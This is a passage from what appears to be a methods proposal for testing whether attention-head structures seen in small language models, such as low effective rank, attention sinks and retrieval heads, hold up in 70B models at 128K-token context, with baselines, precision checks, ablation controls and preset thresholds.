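Repeating this at 70B would take a great deal of computation. OlmPool took about 170,000 H100-hours, or 6,500 per model. A 70B model with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters would need about 100 times as much computation as one of those models, or 650,000 H100-hours for each starting point. Researchers will probably have to estimate this variation in small models and assume that it is similar in large ones.

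OlmPool also can't show how model design affects retrieval heads, since retrieval scores were very low in all its models, perhaps because their training was so short. But it has 38 checkpoints per model, so researchers can compare attention before and after long-context training.

### More keys or more distant keys?

A longer text adds keys, many of them far from the query. It also changes the vectors of later tokens, because each has drawn information from more text. One 128K run and one short run are enough to separate these effects. In every row of the table, the queries are the final 1,024 tokens.

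| Keys | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|
| The final 1,024 tokens, run as a separate text | Starting point |
| The same tokens at the end of the 128K text | The text before them |
| 1,024 consecutive tokens from 100,000 positions earlier | Distance |
| Every 128th token of the whole text | Range of positions and topics |
| All 131,072 tokens | Number of keys |

The first four rows use tables of the same size, so the tendency of small samples to look low-dimensional affects them equally. If the effective rank were about 15 in the first three rows and 45 in the last two, the rise would come from the variety of the text and the wider range of positions, not from the number of keys or their distance alone.

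### Random baselines

Each statistic needs its own baseline, because a pattern that also occurs in random data is weak evidence that training produced it. The effective rank should be compared with that of random queries and keys that have no preferred direction, which is about 99 at 1,024 tokens and 115 at 131,072.

Giving the random vectors the same average and the same variance in every direction as the model's own vectors would make the test of effective rank circular. The singular values depend only on QᵀQ and K_cᵀK_c, which summarise those variances, so the random vectors would have almost the same effective rank as the model's. Matching the variances is the right choice for μ_K and the inverse participation ratio (IPR), because these depend on individual tokens.

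Researchers should also run an untrained model of the same design on the same texts, to separate the effects of training from those of the design. Without this control, if they found Lee's μ_K of about 1.5 at 70B, they could mistake it for an effect of training, even though untrained models have it too.

### Texts and numerical precision

Lee's 3,000-word excerpts are far too short for this study, since 131,072 tokens is roughly 100,000 words of English. Even the whole of *Hamlet* would be too short, though *A Tale of Two Cities* would be long enough. The texts should also include material the model is unlikely to have memorised. OlmPool measured attention on 100 documents drawn equally from books, government reports, web PDFs and legal texts. Code and recent documents would be useful additions.

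Joining short documents is an easy way to reach 128K tokens, but the result differs from one long document. It contains more unrelated topics, which could raise the effective rank, and nothing in one document helps predict the next. It may also be unlike the training data. Barbero and colleagues describe a training method, which Meta used for Llama 3, that prevents tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence. Researchers should test both and report the results separately, since people also give models collections of unrelated documents.

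Uncertainty estimates should treat texts, not heads, as the sample. All 5,120 heads process the same text, so an unusual feature such as a long table of numbers could affect thousands of them at once. Researchers can draw 100 texts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculate the median over heads. They can repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as an interval. The interval covers variation between texts but can't be used to predict how another 70B model would behave.

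Rounding could distort the weakest components. Large models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can be off by up to 0.06 when storing a value near 20. If the keys have a shared part of about 20 and a token-specific part of about 1, centring removes the shared part but leaves the rounding error, which is then up to 6% of what remains. Converting to 32 bits before centring prevents further loss but can't restore lost digits. In the original survey, Lee ran models of up to 3B in 32 bits and Mistral 7B in 16. Running the 70B model in 32 bits on a few short texts would show which statistics are reliable. The effective rank at 90% should hardly change, but the condition number might, because it depends on the weakest direction.

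### Testing specialised heads

A fixed selectivity threshold gets easier to pass as the text gets longer, so researchers should classify heads by the share of their attention that goes to the target token. They could require at least 10% at every length. They should choose the heads on one set of texts and test them on another, because heads chosen for scoring high on one set tend to score lower on others.

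Each ablation should be compared with ablations of at least 20 random sets of heads. Each random set should have as many heads as the chosen set from each layer and from each group that shares keys. If all the heads were interchangeable, ablating the chosen set would have less than a 5% chance of doing more damage than ablating any of the 20 random sets.

This part of the study would require the most compute. Testing 20 random sets on 50 prompts requires 1,000 model runs, or about 30 GPU-hours at 128K under the same assumptions as before. An option that uses less compute is to run the intact model on the text once, store its key-value cache, and disable heads only while the model processes the question and generates the answer. That would identify heads the model needs to look up information but miss heads it needs while reading the text.

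### When to say that a structure persists

Researchers should set the criteria before they see the results, as Yang and Li did for their prediction of coverage budgets. The thresholds below are a proposal and don't come from any published study.

| Structure | Measurement | Persists | Doesn't persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few dimensions | Median effective rank, as a share of the random value | At most one third | At least two thirds |
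| Spread-out patterns | Median IPR × L over the components that hold 90% of the variance | Below 6 | Above 30 |
| Even key lengths | Median μ_K, relative to matched random keys | At most 1.5 times | At least 3 times |
| Specialised heads | Loss of accuracy when the top 5% of heads for a task are disabled | At least half, and more than with any random set | No more than with the median random set |
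| First-token sinks | Share of heads giving the first token over 30% of their attention, relative to the share at 1,024 tokens | At least half | Less than a tenth |
| Concentrated attention | Growth of the median 90% coverage budget from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens, leaving out the first token | Less than 11-fold | More than 64-fold |

A result would count only if its whole 95% interval fell on one side of the threshold, and would otherwise be undecided. At 128K tokens, the thresholds for effective rank are 38 and 77 components. Small models on short texts are well under the lower one. Keys pooled over a whole corpus use about 80 dimensions, so scores with an effective rank that high would fail the test. For spread, random patterns give an IPR × L of about 3, and the thresholds are two and ten times that value. For coverage, a budget that grew in proportion to the text would increase 128-fold,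 and the threshold of 11 is about the square root of 128.

Researchers can apply the first four criteria in every cell of the grid, which would show whether a failure came from model size, context length or the combination. The last two criteria measure the effect of length and should be applied to the 8B and 70B models separately. Medians can hide a change in a few dozen heads, so researchers should also publish the results for every head.

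These thresholds test whether the same qualitative pattern appears. Showing that a quantity keeps the same value requires a stricter test, in which the 95% interval for the ratio of the 70B result to the 8B result must lie between 0.8 and 1.25. Finding no significant difference wouldn't be enough, because a study with too few texts would also find none.

To test whether a trend continues, researchers could fit it to smaller models and predict the result for the largest model before measuring it. Qwen2.5 suits this test because its five models from 1.5B to 32B have the same head dimension as its 72B model. Its smaller models accept only 32K tokens, so researchers would have to make the prediction at 32K or below.
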